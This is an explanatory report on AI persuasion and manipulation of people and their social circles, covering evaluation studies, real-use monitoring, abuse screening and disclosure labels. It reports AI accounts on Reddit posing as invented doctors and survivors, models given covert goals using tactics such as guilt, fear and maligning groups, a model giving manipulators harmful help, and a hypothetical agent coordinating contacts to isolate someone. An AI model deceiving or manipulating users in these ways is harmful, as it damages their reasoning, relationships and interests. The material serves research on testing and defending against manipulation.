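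University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments over about four months in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The accounts posed as doctors, lawyers and a survivor of sexual assault, among others. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data, and they dropped the study when users and moderators protested.

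Users marked 137 times that an AI account had changed or seriously challenged their view. The researchers reported success rates of 17 and 18 per cent for two versions of the AI, against about 3 per cent for human users. But 137 out of 1,783 is less than 8 per cent, so the researchers must have calculated these rates some other way, which makes the comparison hard to judge. The accounts posed as invented people in real discussions, but they were strangers to the users and did not try to influence anyone's friends.

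AI can also change a social environment by editing what people write to one another. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* describes a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, in which language models rewrote posts on contested topics. The models shifted the position the posts expressed even when the researchers told them to keep the meaning, and models from different companies often shifted it in the same direction. When the researchers simulated the spread of such posts through real networks from X and Facebook, the small shifts accumulated into a larger change in opinion. The researchers measured the rewriting directly, but they only simulated its effect on opinion.

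### Would a far more capable agent do better?

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in a post that Tadepalli quotes that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. He appears to have been right about written arguments with paid strangers. People still disagree about how much further this ability can grow and whether it would work on a person's relationships.

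Gains in persuasion from more computing power and different training methods have been modest, though people who expect much larger effects can point to the trend. In experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. A hundredfold increase would add only about 3 points if the trend continued. Training methods mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

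A more capable agent might also build a better model of its target. Personal information has added little so far, but the researchers gave their systems only a few facts about each person, which is a poor test of what an agent could do with years of someone's private messages.

Many coordinated contacts could matter more than skill in any one conversation. In the damped version of Ruth's office, each side's reaction had a strength of 0.3, and the loop starts to grow when the product of the two strengths passes 0.16. An agent that could influence only Ruth would have to make her react about 78 per cent more strongly to reach that point. If it could also influence her colleagues, it would have to make each side react only a third more strongly. No experiment has tested this on real people, but the example shows how measuring small effects on several people separately could understate their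 combined danger.

Evidence for the sceptics' claim that people are vigilant is mixed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after the conversations that promoted the conspiracy. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many false claims a persuader made and how strongly people felt that their partner had made things up.

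People may be more careful about what they pass on. Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Conversations arguing against a conspiracy made the posts much more accurate, while those promoting one had little effect on them. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs. If people behave this way with their friends, a rumour planted with one person may not travel far, and the target can recover if someone corrects it.

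Social reactions are also hard to predict. Suppose an agent correctly predicts each person's reaction 80 per cent of the time, and its plan depends on five reactions in a row. The plan would work only about a third of the time. A more capable agent would predict better, but a colleague may be short with Ruth because he slept badly, and the agent could not have learned that from any message it could read.

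However, an agent could watch what happened and adjust instead of following a fixed plan. That would take more contacts, and each one would give someone another chance to become suspicious. If each of twenty contacts had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading someone to warn the target, the agent would have only about a 36 per cent chance of completing all twenty without a warning.

The sceptics' case is strongest against plans that depend on specific people doing specific things, such as a friend ending a friendship by a certain date. It is weaker against cruder aims. Colin only wanted Ruth to keep away from the team, and he didn't have to predict what any one colleague would do, because coolness from almost any of them would have kept her away. An agent that had a similar aim and someone's attention every day would not need to predict people much better than current systems do.

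## How to test an AI system for manipulation

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it would treat a user the way Colin treated Ruth. Evaluators try to find out by setting up conversations and recording what the system writes and what people do afterwards. The answer depends on how they design the test. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, personal finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

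### Defining the harm and choosing the setting

An evaluator has to measure damage to a person's reasoning separately from damage to their interests. Akbulut and colleagues measured damage to reasoning by propensity (how often a system uses manipulative tactics) and damage to interests by efficacy (how far its attempts change what people believe or do).

Efficacy is only a rough substitute for harm. Someone who changes her mind about high-speed rail has not obviously been harmed, whichever side she ends up on. Efficacy also counts every change of mind, whether a good argument or a manipulative one caused it. It shows that a model can change people's minds, but the evaluator has to assume that the model could also do so for a harmful purpose.

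Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five messages with the model, and rated it again. The researchers then asked them to act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. The results differed by topic and country. On health and policy, Indian participants were more willing to act than British or American ones, although their views strengthened less often. A developer can't assume that a result from one country holds in another.

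None of the three topics is much like Ruth's problem. The researchers list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing, and people are most likely to discuss their friends and partners with a chatbot in these settings.

Five exchanges is also very short. In the amplifying version of Ruth's office, an evaluator who stopped after five rounds would have concluded that she was recovering.

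### Choosing a comparison group

Some people change their minds whatever they read, so a test needs a comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues divided participants into three roughly equal groups. The first talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. The second talked to a model that had the covert goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The third read six cards that all favoured one side, and did not talk to an AI.

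The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows the percentage of people whose views moved in the direction the model or the cards favoured. A view "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. It "reversed" if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

| Topic and outcome | AI told to use tactics | AI with covert goal only | Cards |
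|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 56 | 55 | 47 |
| Policy, reversed | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Finance, strengthened | 49 | 42 | 17 |
| Finance, reversed | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Health, strengthened | 59 | 50 | 58 |
| Health, reversed | 55 | 41 | 46 |

On health, the AI with only a covert goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views (odds ratio 0.73). Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it dull to talk to, since participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics.

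The cards themselves may also explain part of the result. The health cards were presented as reviews from ordinary users and worked very well, while the finance cards were presented as analysts' opinions and strengthened few people's views. The AI with only a covert goal strengthened more people's views on health (50 per cent) than on finance (42 per cent), but its odds of doing so were 0.73 times those of the cards on health and 3.53 times on finance. However, the AI reversed fewer views on health than on finance, so the weak finance cards explain only part of the difference between the topics.

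Comparing an AI with cards shows what a conversation adds to reading. To find out what manipulation adds, an evaluator would also need an AI that argued openly for the same side. Another group could talk to an AI that took no side and tried to help, like the first assistant in the study by Sabour and colleagues.

### Why more tactics did not reliably mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative tactics ("cues") in the model's replies. They counted cues only in the policy experiments, because they had checked their automated judge only on that topic. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a covert goal, yet the model changed about as many minds in both cases.

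Ordinary arguments may account for most of the persuasion in both groups, and some tactics may have made people more resistant. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned a group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The model may, for example, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

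The finding that the frequency of manipulation doesn't predict its success comes mainly from the policy experiments, and the results on health and finance give some reason to be cautious about it. On health, the model instructed to manipulate reversed 55 per cent of opposing views, compared with 41 per cent for the model without those instructions. On finance, it strengthened 49 per cent of views, compared with 42 per cent. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The extra tactics may have helped on these topics, but we can't tell without a count of manipulative cues. Evaluators should therefore measure propensity and efficacy on the same topic.

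### Which tactics concern other people

Five of the eight cues concern the target alone. They are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, and making someone doubt their own perception. The other three involve the social environment:

- **Doubt in the environment** means making someone distrust information from the people around them or from institutions such as the news.
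- **Othering and maligning** means setting one group against another and blaming or disparaging the outsiders.
- **Social conformity pressure** means pushing someone to follow the norms of another person or a group.

In a conversation about policy, "doubt in the environment" probably concerns newspapers more often than friends. A judge using these definitions might also miss Colin's remark, because he made a false claim about what Ruth's colleagues thought of her without telling her to distrust what they said or calling them bad people. An evaluator worried about relationships should add a ninth cue for unsupported claims about what particular people think or feel.

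All eight cues describe what the model writes to the target, so even a perfect count of them would not show whether the target's friends began to behave differently.

### When the user is the manipulator

A chatbot can also help its user manipulate someone else, as it would if Colin asked it for advice about Ruth. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tests for this with 110 prompts. Half are written as if from manipulators who want help with things like keeping up a false identity, and half as if from people on the receiving end who want to set limits or know whether something is a warning sign. A good system refuses the first kind of request and helps with the second, so a test that counted only refusals would reward a system for turning victims away.

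The researchers tested a version of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, running locally in an agent program called OpenClaw. The model gave harmful help to 38 of the 55 manipulators (69 per cent) and to one of the 55 people seeking protection. A general safety instruction reduced the rate for manipulators only to 60 per cent. In a separate test with short conversation histories, the model helped 6 of 20 manipulators.

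Tan and colleagues then added a filter that replaced risky replies with a refusal. Their automated judge found no harmful help afterward, but the filter blocked replies based on that same judge's scores. A second judge also found none, which is better evidence.

When the filter didn't know which kind of user was asking, it wrongly blocked a correct answer. A person had asked whether a chat partner was being manipulative by saying that nobody else understood them, and the model had pointed out the isolating language. This mistake matters because someone in that position may have few other people to ask.

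The test used one local model, so its results can't show how commercial chatbots would do. It also had no human targets, so it measured the model's willingness to help but not whether the help would have worked.

### Automated judges and simulated users

Both teams used language models to read the replies. Akbulut and colleagues' judge classified about 95 per cent of the clear examples correctly, but agreed with human labellers on only 57 per cent of a difficult set. When experts reviewed a few of the difficult examples, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the lay labellers was slightly below zero. The researchers take this as support for their judge, but 0.15 is very low and suggests that people don't yet share a clear idea of what counts as a cue. The figures of 30.3 and 8.8 per cent are therefore more useful for comparing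 the two models than as exact rates.

Three people labelled a sample of the model replies from Tan and colleagues' study. They agreed well on whether the model had refused (0.90), but only moderately on whether it had given harmful help (0.49). Relationship advice is hard to judge without knowing what the user will do with it.

The 36.4 per cent rate of harmful help reported for the paper's second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, probably covers all 110 prompts, not just the 55 from manipulators. The same row of results includes a figure of 48.2 per cent, which matches 53 out of 110 but no whole number out of 55. If the row does cover all the prompts, the second judge found 40 harmful replies and the first found 39. If it covers only the manipulators' prompts, the second judge's rate was about half the first's. Their counts still differed for the general safety instruction, which reduced the harmful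 replies to 20 by the second judge's count and 34 by the first's.

Tests with simulated users can overstate how often a model manipulates real people. Akbulut and colleagues also had language models play the participants, with varying expertise and resistance. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 per cent of replies when the model was told to use them and 22.3 per cent when it had only a covert goal, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers think simulated people behave differently in conversation. The researchers could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no human would read the results.

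Simulations are still useful for finding out cheaply what a system might write. When the model only had to help a simulated person decide, cues appeared in 1.9 per cent of replies. This condition is the closest to everyday use, but it wasn't tested with real people. Simulations can't measure how well manipulation works, because they involve no real people whose minds could change.

### Protecting participants

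Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot can ruin someone's friendships by having it try. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes to a few pounds or dollars and used invented campaign groups, investment funds and food supplements. A review committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it.

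These precautions limit what researchers can conclude from the results. A model that persuades someone to invest a small bonus may fail to persuade her to leave her husband. It may also be more persuasive with desperate people, whom an ethical study would have good reason to exclude.

The researchers also stopped participants from leaving the browser window so they wouldn't discover that the campaign groups didn't exist. This made the experiment possible but also prevented participants from looking things up or asking a friend. The results may therefore overstate what a model can do to someone with good independent contacts.

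### Monitoring real use

Evaluators can look for serious harm without causing it by analysing real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Software summarised patterns without showing the researchers individual users' messages. A version of Claude rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs or lead them to leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot.

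The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study puts the rates at about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for decisions. These rates do not measure manipulation. Users mostly asked for the chatbot's verdicts. The chatbot seldom invented facts, and distortion usually came from its agreeing with what users already believed.

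Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because people who are misled may not realise it or may never tell the chatbot. But false alarms can inflate the measured rate of such a rare event. If the judge wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, this alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two thirds of the reported 0.076 per cent. The researchers found that more than 95 per cent of the judge's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this check is too coarse to rule out that many false alarms.

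The overall rate is also a poor guide to personal conversations, because about 40 per cent of the conversations involved software development, where fewer than 1 per cent had even moderate potential for any of the three problems. For relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8 per cent.

The distorted beliefs were most often about what other people think or feel. Most of the patterns escalated as users built on each confirmation. A chatbot that confirms Ruth's suspicion that her colleagues dislike her has much the same effect as Colin's remark, even if Ruth raised the idea herself.

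In one group of about 50 of these conversations, users sent partners, relatives or romantic interests messages that the chatbot had written or helped with. Many regretted it at once, and some of the messages made conflicts worse or led the recipient to block the user. Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow how the recipients' reactions affected the user later. They also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so their study can't show how often people ask Claude for the kind of help that Tan and colleagues tested.

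Users' ratings are no substitute for this kind of monitoring. People rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. Even those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs continued to rate their conversations highly, although people who had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it gave lower ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also examined what training rewards, which helps in deciding whether a harmful reply is manipulation or a stray error. They generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and selected the best one using a preference model, a program used in training to predict which replies people will prefer. Selecting replies this way did not much change how often they took over the user's judgement, so on these prompts the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged this behaviour in Claude.

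### Testing influence that passes through several people

Akbulut and colleagues say that their method only partly addresses the manipulation of groups, because each participant talked to the model alone. To test for a loop like Ruth's, researchers would have to follow everyone in a group, asking each member several times what they thought of the others and recording how they treated them. They could then estimate the four quantities in the two-variable model, which are how strongly each side reacted and how quickly each side recovered.

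The experiment would also need a version without the loop. In half of the groups, for example, researchers could relay all messages between the target and the other members, keeping the tone neutral. The target would still hold the false belief but would never see anyone grow cooler. The difference between the two halves would show how much the group's reactions added.

Such a study would need many groups, because people in the same team influence one another and their results are not independent. If answers within teams of six had a correlation of 0.3, a thousand participants would provide about as much information as 400 unconnected people.

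The ethical problem is also larger, because the experiment changes relationships between people who may meet again. To reduce the risk, researchers could use temporary groups of strangers and plant a pleasant belief, for example that the others enjoyed the target's company. This would still show whether reactions build on one another, though people may react more strongly to rejection than to praise. Everyone would have to consent, including those who never talk to the AI, and the researchers would need to agree in advance when to stop.

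Researchers should also debrief the group together. If they told only the target that the belief was false, the others might still hold opinions based on how the target had behaved. They could also use the debriefing to test a defence, by correcting the belief earlier in some groups and seeing how quickly relations returned to normal.

### Manipulation in developers' safety frameworks

A test affects a model's release only if the developer has decided what result would delay the release. Google DeepMind used this method in its Gemini 3 Pro report under the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models. Akbulut and colleagues also note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to mention manipulation or related ideas in documents about their models.

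The paper mentions the risk but doesn't propose a limit for it. Suppose a developer held back any model that, with only a covert goal, at least doubled the odds of reversing someone's view compared with cards. Gemini's odds ratios were 3.05 on finance, 1.83 on policy and 0.79 on health, so the developer would hold it back after a test on finance but release it after a test on policy or health. Gemini might also have passed on finance if the cards had been more persuasive. A usable limit would have to specify the topic, the comparison group, the model's instructions and the length of the conversations.

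The length of an interaction also matters for safeguards after release. Anthropic says its current safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. A chatbot might agree with Ruth on Monday that a colleague was short with her, and on Thursday that she would feel calmer eating alone. Both replies would probably pass a check applied to each one separately.

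## How to judge whether a person is being manipulated

An evaluator can repeat a conversation a thousand times, but a friend of Ruth's may see her only once a week, a clinician may have a single appointment, and a moderator may have only a few reported messages. These people can rarely observe manipulation directly, but they can look for changes that a manipulator would probably cause, and then ask how often the same changes happen without manipulation.

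### Which changes matter

Losing independent contacts matters most, because those contacts could contradict a false story and weaken an amplifying loop. The World Health Organization, quoted in *Detecting Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence*, counts cutting someone off from family and friends as controlling behaviour, along with restricting their access to money, work, education or medical care. The number of friends a person has is a poor guide, because the friends may all rely on one source, and some people have always been happy with two. Comparing the person's life with how they lived a year ago is more useful, as is asking how any lost friendships ended and what each side had heard about the other.

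It is also worrying if one person, or one chatbot, explains everyone else's motives. Motives are hard to check, and almost any behaviour can be made to fit a claim about them. If Colin told Ruth that a friendly colleague was only being nice because the manager had asked her to, the colleague's kindness would seem to confirm his story. An honest adviser will sometimes admit that he doesn't know what a colleague meant, and suggest that Ruth ask her.

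Secrecy and urgency both make it harder to check a story. Someone can't easily test a story she has promised not to repeat, and she has no time to test it if she must decide tonight. But honest people keep secrets too. A woman who plans to leave an abusive partner, for example, may have to hide her plans from him to stay safe, so a friend can ask who is being kept out and for how long. An adviser's request to hide their own part in a decision is harder to explain innocently than a request to keep an illness private. If the decision is urgent, the friend can ask where the deadline comes from, since a landlord or a college will usually confirm a real one.

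Growing reliance often shows in small decisions. Someone who used to answer messages on her own may start checking every reply with her partner or a chatbot first. New employees and people who are ill also rely on others, but usually less as they settle in or recover. It can help to find out what happens when the person disagrees with her adviser, or can't reach them for a weekend.

Except for isolation, the argument for these signs is based mainly on how the loops work, and there seems to be no good measurement of how often the signs appear in people who aren't being manipulated.

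### What screening questionnaires can detect

Researchers have tested short questionnaires that screen for abuse by a partner, and report their sensitivity (the share of affected people they identify) and specificity (the share of unaffected people they clear).

Sohal, Eldridge and Feder (2007), in *The sensitivity and specificity of four questions (HARK)*, tested four yes-or-no questions on 232 women in doctors' waiting rooms in east London. The questions ask whether, in the past year, a partner or former partner has humiliated or emotionally abused the woman, made her afraid, forced her into sexual activity or physically hurt her. When a single yes counted as a positive result, the questions had a sensitivity of 81 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, measured against a 30-item questionnaire.

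None of the four questions is about isolation, but the longer questionnaire has items on whether the partner tried to keep the woman from her family or turn her family, friends and children against her. The study also left out women who had come with another adult. This protected their privacy but may have excluded some whose partners never let them go anywhere alone.

Other questionnaires vary widely in accuracy. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025) covers nine studies of questionnaires about abuse in the past year. The questionnaires detected 26 to 87 per cent of people who had been abused in that time and correctly ruled out abuse for 80 to 97 per cent of those who had not. In a separate study of 53 men, two short questionnaires detected only about a third of those who had experienced psychological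 abuse.

A questionnaire can also detect partner violence well but miss control. HITS asks whether a partner hurts, insults, threatens or screams at someone. *Design and Development of a Suite of Intimate Partner Violence Screening* reports that it has a sensitivity of 88 per cent but fails to identify coercive and controlling behaviour. The designers of the app described in that paper therefore added questions, such as whether a partner controls what the person wears.

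*Validation of a cyberbullying questionnaire as a screening tool* tested two questions closer to this subject, about harassment and control through electronic devices, in a survey of 477 young women in Madrid. Of the women who had experienced partner violence, 47 per cent tested positive, as did fewer than 1 per cent of the others. A positive result was therefore strong evidence of partner violence, but about 6 per cent of the women with a negative result had also experienced it, compared with 10.7 per cent of the whole group.

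Newer scales measure coercive control itself. *Validation of the Coercive-Composite Abuse Scale (C-CAS) in an Australian sample* used data from 854 women to develop questions on psychological control, sexual and reproductive coercion, severe control and threats made through technology. *Psychometric Properties of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale* (Wilson and Timmons Fritz, 2021) tested questions about demands, threats and surveillance on 541 people. In both studies, the answers were consistent and related to other measures roughly as expected. These results make the scales useful for research, but a clinician can't tell from them how many cases the scales would miss or falsely identify.

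Friends and moderators usually have to judge from outside. Weissflog, Ham and colleagues (2025) had people look for coercive control in police reports. Two readers of 20 fictional reports agreed only moderately about which kinds were present, and disagreed about tactics that didn't match the examples they had been given. On 20 real reports, with a checklist of 130 items, agreement on how many were present was good (0.78, where 1 is perfect), though readers who agree can both be wrong. A friend who writes down "he answered her phone and told me she was asleep" will therefore be more useful to a clinician than one who reports that he seems controlling.

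The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force notes that people are more likely to disclose abuse when a clinician asks directly and in private. A video call may not be private, because a partner could be listening. Even when asked in private, people may deny abuse out of fear. In two trials, researchers found no sign that the questions did harm.

When manipulation is hidden, people may also answer no because they don't know about it. Ruth could answer every question on these forms truthfully and still score zero, because Colin isn't her partner and, as far as she knows, he did her a favour.

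### Why one sign proves little

As an invented example, suppose that 1 person in 200 is being manipulated, and that a sign such as a sudden loss of friends appears in 80 per cent of manipulated people and 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, 50 are being manipulated, and 40 of them show the sign, but 995 of the other 9,950 people show it too. Someone with the sign therefore has about a 4 per cent chance (40 in 1,035) of being manipulated.

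A second sign with the same accuracy helps a lot if it is independent of the first, meaning that within each group, people who show the first sign are no more likely than the rest to show the second. It helps much less if the signs tend to occur together. In the last row of the table, 90 per cent of affected people with the first sign also show the second, as do half of unaffected people with the first sign.

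| Signs present | Affected people | Unaffected people | Chance of being affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 995 | 4% |
| Two, independent | 32 | about 100 | 24% |
| Two that tend to occur together | 36 | about 498 | 7% |

Real signs are more like the last row, because one ordinary event can produce several of them. A woman who moves to another city for a new relationship sees less of her old friends, relies more on her partner and has to make many quick decisions. Depression can also make someone withdraw and lean on one person. An observer's suspicion can link the signs too, as when a sister who feels dropped suspects the new partner and then notices every hurried phone call.

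The results from the London waiting rooms suggest the same problem. A yes to exactly one of the four questions multiplied the odds of abuse by about 9, and a yes to exactly two by about 15. If the questions had been independent and equally informative, the second figure would have been in the hundreds. The sample was small, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 49, but even 49 is far below the hundreds.

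The starting figure matters as much as the sign. In those waiting rooms, 23 per cent of the women had been abused in the past year. Starting from that figure, the invented sign would mean a chance of about 70 per cent instead of 4. If only 1 woman in 200 had been abused, a positive result on the four questions would mean about a 7.5 per cent chance of abuse, rather than the 83 per cent that Sohal and colleagues found. A friend who has seen a partner take someone's keys should also start from a much higher figure than a stranger.

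A 4 per cent chance is still eight times the original risk, which is reason enough to ring Ruth and ask how she is, but not to accuse Colin. On a platform with a million users, the invented sign would correctly flag 4,000 people and wrongly flag 99,500. Moderators could use it to help decide which conversations to review, but if they suspended accounts because of it, they would mostly punish people who had done nothing.

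### When someone believes in a hidden campaign

Some people are certain that a large, coordinated group is following and harassing them. They often call this gang-stalking and themselves "targeted individuals". *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* describes how the supposed campaign often consists of many small acts, such as strangers clearing their throats or giving dirty looks. Many who hold this belief can't name a clear motive, and think the aim is to make them appear mentally ill.

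Sheridan and James (2015), in *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)*, analysed responses to an anonymous online questionnaire. Of 1,040 people whose answers met research definitions of stalking, 128 (12.3 per cent) reported stalking by a group. The researchers judged all 128 of these accounts likely to be delusional, compared with only five (3.9 per cent) of 128 randomly chosen accounts of a single stalker. There is therefore much more reason to take a report of one stalker at face value.

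The respondents chose to take part, and an online questionnaire can't replace a clinical interview. Even if every judgement was correct, 128 cases couldn't rule out that 2 or 3 per cent of such complaints are true. Stalking Risk Profile, a website run by stalking specialists, makes the slightly more cautious claim that the "vast majority" of people who make these complaints appear to have delusions.

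The grounds for calling such accounts delusional also need care. *Haunted people syndrome revisited* (Lange, Houran and colleagues, 2020), a reanalysis of the same data co-authored by Sheridan, calls them "arguably delusional". It cites symptoms of depression and trauma, and the fact that complainants usually can't identify a leader or show who is responsible. By contrast, about 80 per cent of stalking victims in general know who their stalker is. But real persecution can cause the same symptoms, and many of the Stasi's targets couldn't have proved who was behind their troubles until they read their files.

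Other features separate the two better. *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)* (Sheridan, James and Roth, 2020) examined 50 accounts that people had published online. Of these, 40 per cent described remote control or mind control, and 80 per cent described a conspiracy by several agencies. Only 20 gave a reason for the campaign, and none of those 20 named a person behind it. Ruth's account, by contrast, would be about a handful of people who know her and could be asked what happened. A story can also be partly right, since a single stalker sometimes recruits people who don't know what they are helping with.

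A false belief can do great harm. In the 2015 study, people who reported group-stalking had more symptoms of depression and trauma, and more trouble at work and in their social lives, than those who reported one stalker. Sheridan and colleagues found that a third of the online accounts mentioned isolation or loneliness, and some writers resented being treated as crazy. The writers found support from others who shared the belief, who may have reinforced it, as chatbots have done with other delusions. In 16 per cent of the accounts, the writers expressed hatred or violent tendencies. Serious violence appears to be rare, but the paper cites four men with such beliefs who together killed 28 people.

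It is just as dangerous to assume that a frightened person is ill. The long questionnaire in the London study counts a partner's attempts to convince a woman's family and friends that she is crazy as emotional abuse. A friend who dismisses her without asking may be repeating what the partner told him. Someone can also have both a delusion and an abusive partner.

### An order of inquiry

No trial appears to have tested which order of questions works best, but questions about immediate safety should come first, because the person may be in danger whether or not the story is true. Thoughts of suicide, plans to attack a supposed persecutor, recent injuries, credible threats and a partner who withholds essential medicine all call for urgent help, from emergency services if the danger is immediate. The friend should ask when the person is alone, and shouldn't confront a suspected abuser, who might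 retaliate against the person.

Next, if the person says "they're all against me," the friend can ask about specific events that other people could have seen, such as "three people left for lunch on Tuesday without asking me." It helps to ask what happened just before and who was there, and to find out separately who suggested the explanation. If a chatbot suggested it, the conversation may still be available to read. The friend might say, "That sounds frightening. I don't know yet what's behind it, but I'd like to hear about Tuesday." This takes the fear seriously without agreeing that there is a plot.

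The friend and the person can then choose one claim to check, preferably one where they would expect a different result if the belief were wrong. They should agree on whom to ask, and avoid anyone who heard the story from the same source. Ruth would do better to ask the outsider who sat in on the hiring meeting than the colleagues who have since become less friendly towards her. One check like this is usually better than a secret investigation, which could frighten her further and give her a real reason to feel watched.

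They should also consider ordinary explanations for the events and for the certainty. The colleagues may have had a deadline on Tuesday. *The weeks before 100 persecutory delusions* surveyed 100 patients about the period before they came to believe that others meant them harm, including any worry, poor sleep, substance use and stressful events. Most commonly, the patients had taken several months to become certain, though some took only a few weeks. There may therefore be time to talk about doubts and get help with sleep before the belief becomes fixed.

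If the independent source contradicts the story, a person who is unsure will often feel some relief. More checks are unlikely to help someone who decides that the source must be part of the plot. It is then better to help them see a doctor about the fear and lost sleep than to keep arguing about the evidence. They may accept that help even if they don't think they are ill. A single contradiction isn't enough for a diagnosis, though, so the doctor should still ask about abuse in private.

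If Ruth checks and finds that nobody argued against her, she will know that Colin's remark was false, but not whether he lied or misheard. Her friend could find out whether he has told other newcomers similar stories. Ruth can have lunch with the team in the meantime.

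## Disclosure, warnings and law

Ruth would have to find an outsider and ask before she could learn that Colin's remark was false. Disclosure can provide some of this help by telling people about the source of a message before they act on it.

Suppose again that a companion chatbot made the remark, because its training favoured whatever keeps lonely users talking. A disclosure could inform Ruth that she is talking to an AI, that a particular company runs it, that it aims to keep her talking, or that one of its sentences casts doubt on her colleagues. She probably knows already that it is an AI. From the company's name, she can learn who profits and where to complain. Knowing the chatbot's aim would help her discount remarks that serve it, and a warning about the specific sentence would show her what to check. She still wouldn't know whether her colleagues argued against her, because a chatbot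 can say something true even when it is trying to manipulate her.

### Labelling a speaker as an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that effect by about 0.1 points compared with no label, and the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 2 points in either direction.

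Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, and others in which the label made little difference. However, people who rate an argument as weak don't necessarily resist it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites several studies in which disclosure changed how people judged AI-generated content more readily than it changed what they selected or shared.

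Labels don't make chatbots less persuasive in live conversations either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5 per cent of them falsely remembered seeing a label.

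A label should be more informative when people would otherwise be wrong about who is speaking. If an AI agent wrote to Ruth's colleagues under the name of someone in another department, a label would reveal the impersonation. These experiments didn't test cases like this.

### Revealing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which named the policy it would argue for and told it to hide its goal. This group's views moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as the other groups'. Its members argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't end it sooner. The researchers revealed the aim, the method and the order to hide the goal all at once, so the results can't show how much each contributed, though the order alone would make most people suspicious.

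The disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign and support stronger penalties for it. A company that must disclose its own aims therefore has a reason to describe them favorably. The researchers argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

A more general warning may also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot about politics, some participants read a few sentences warning that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). It had no detectable effect on their trust in AI generally.

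When the researchers pooled the results, the reduction was modest, about 2 points on the 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, and this worked no better than the general warning. The researchers measured views right after the conversation, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

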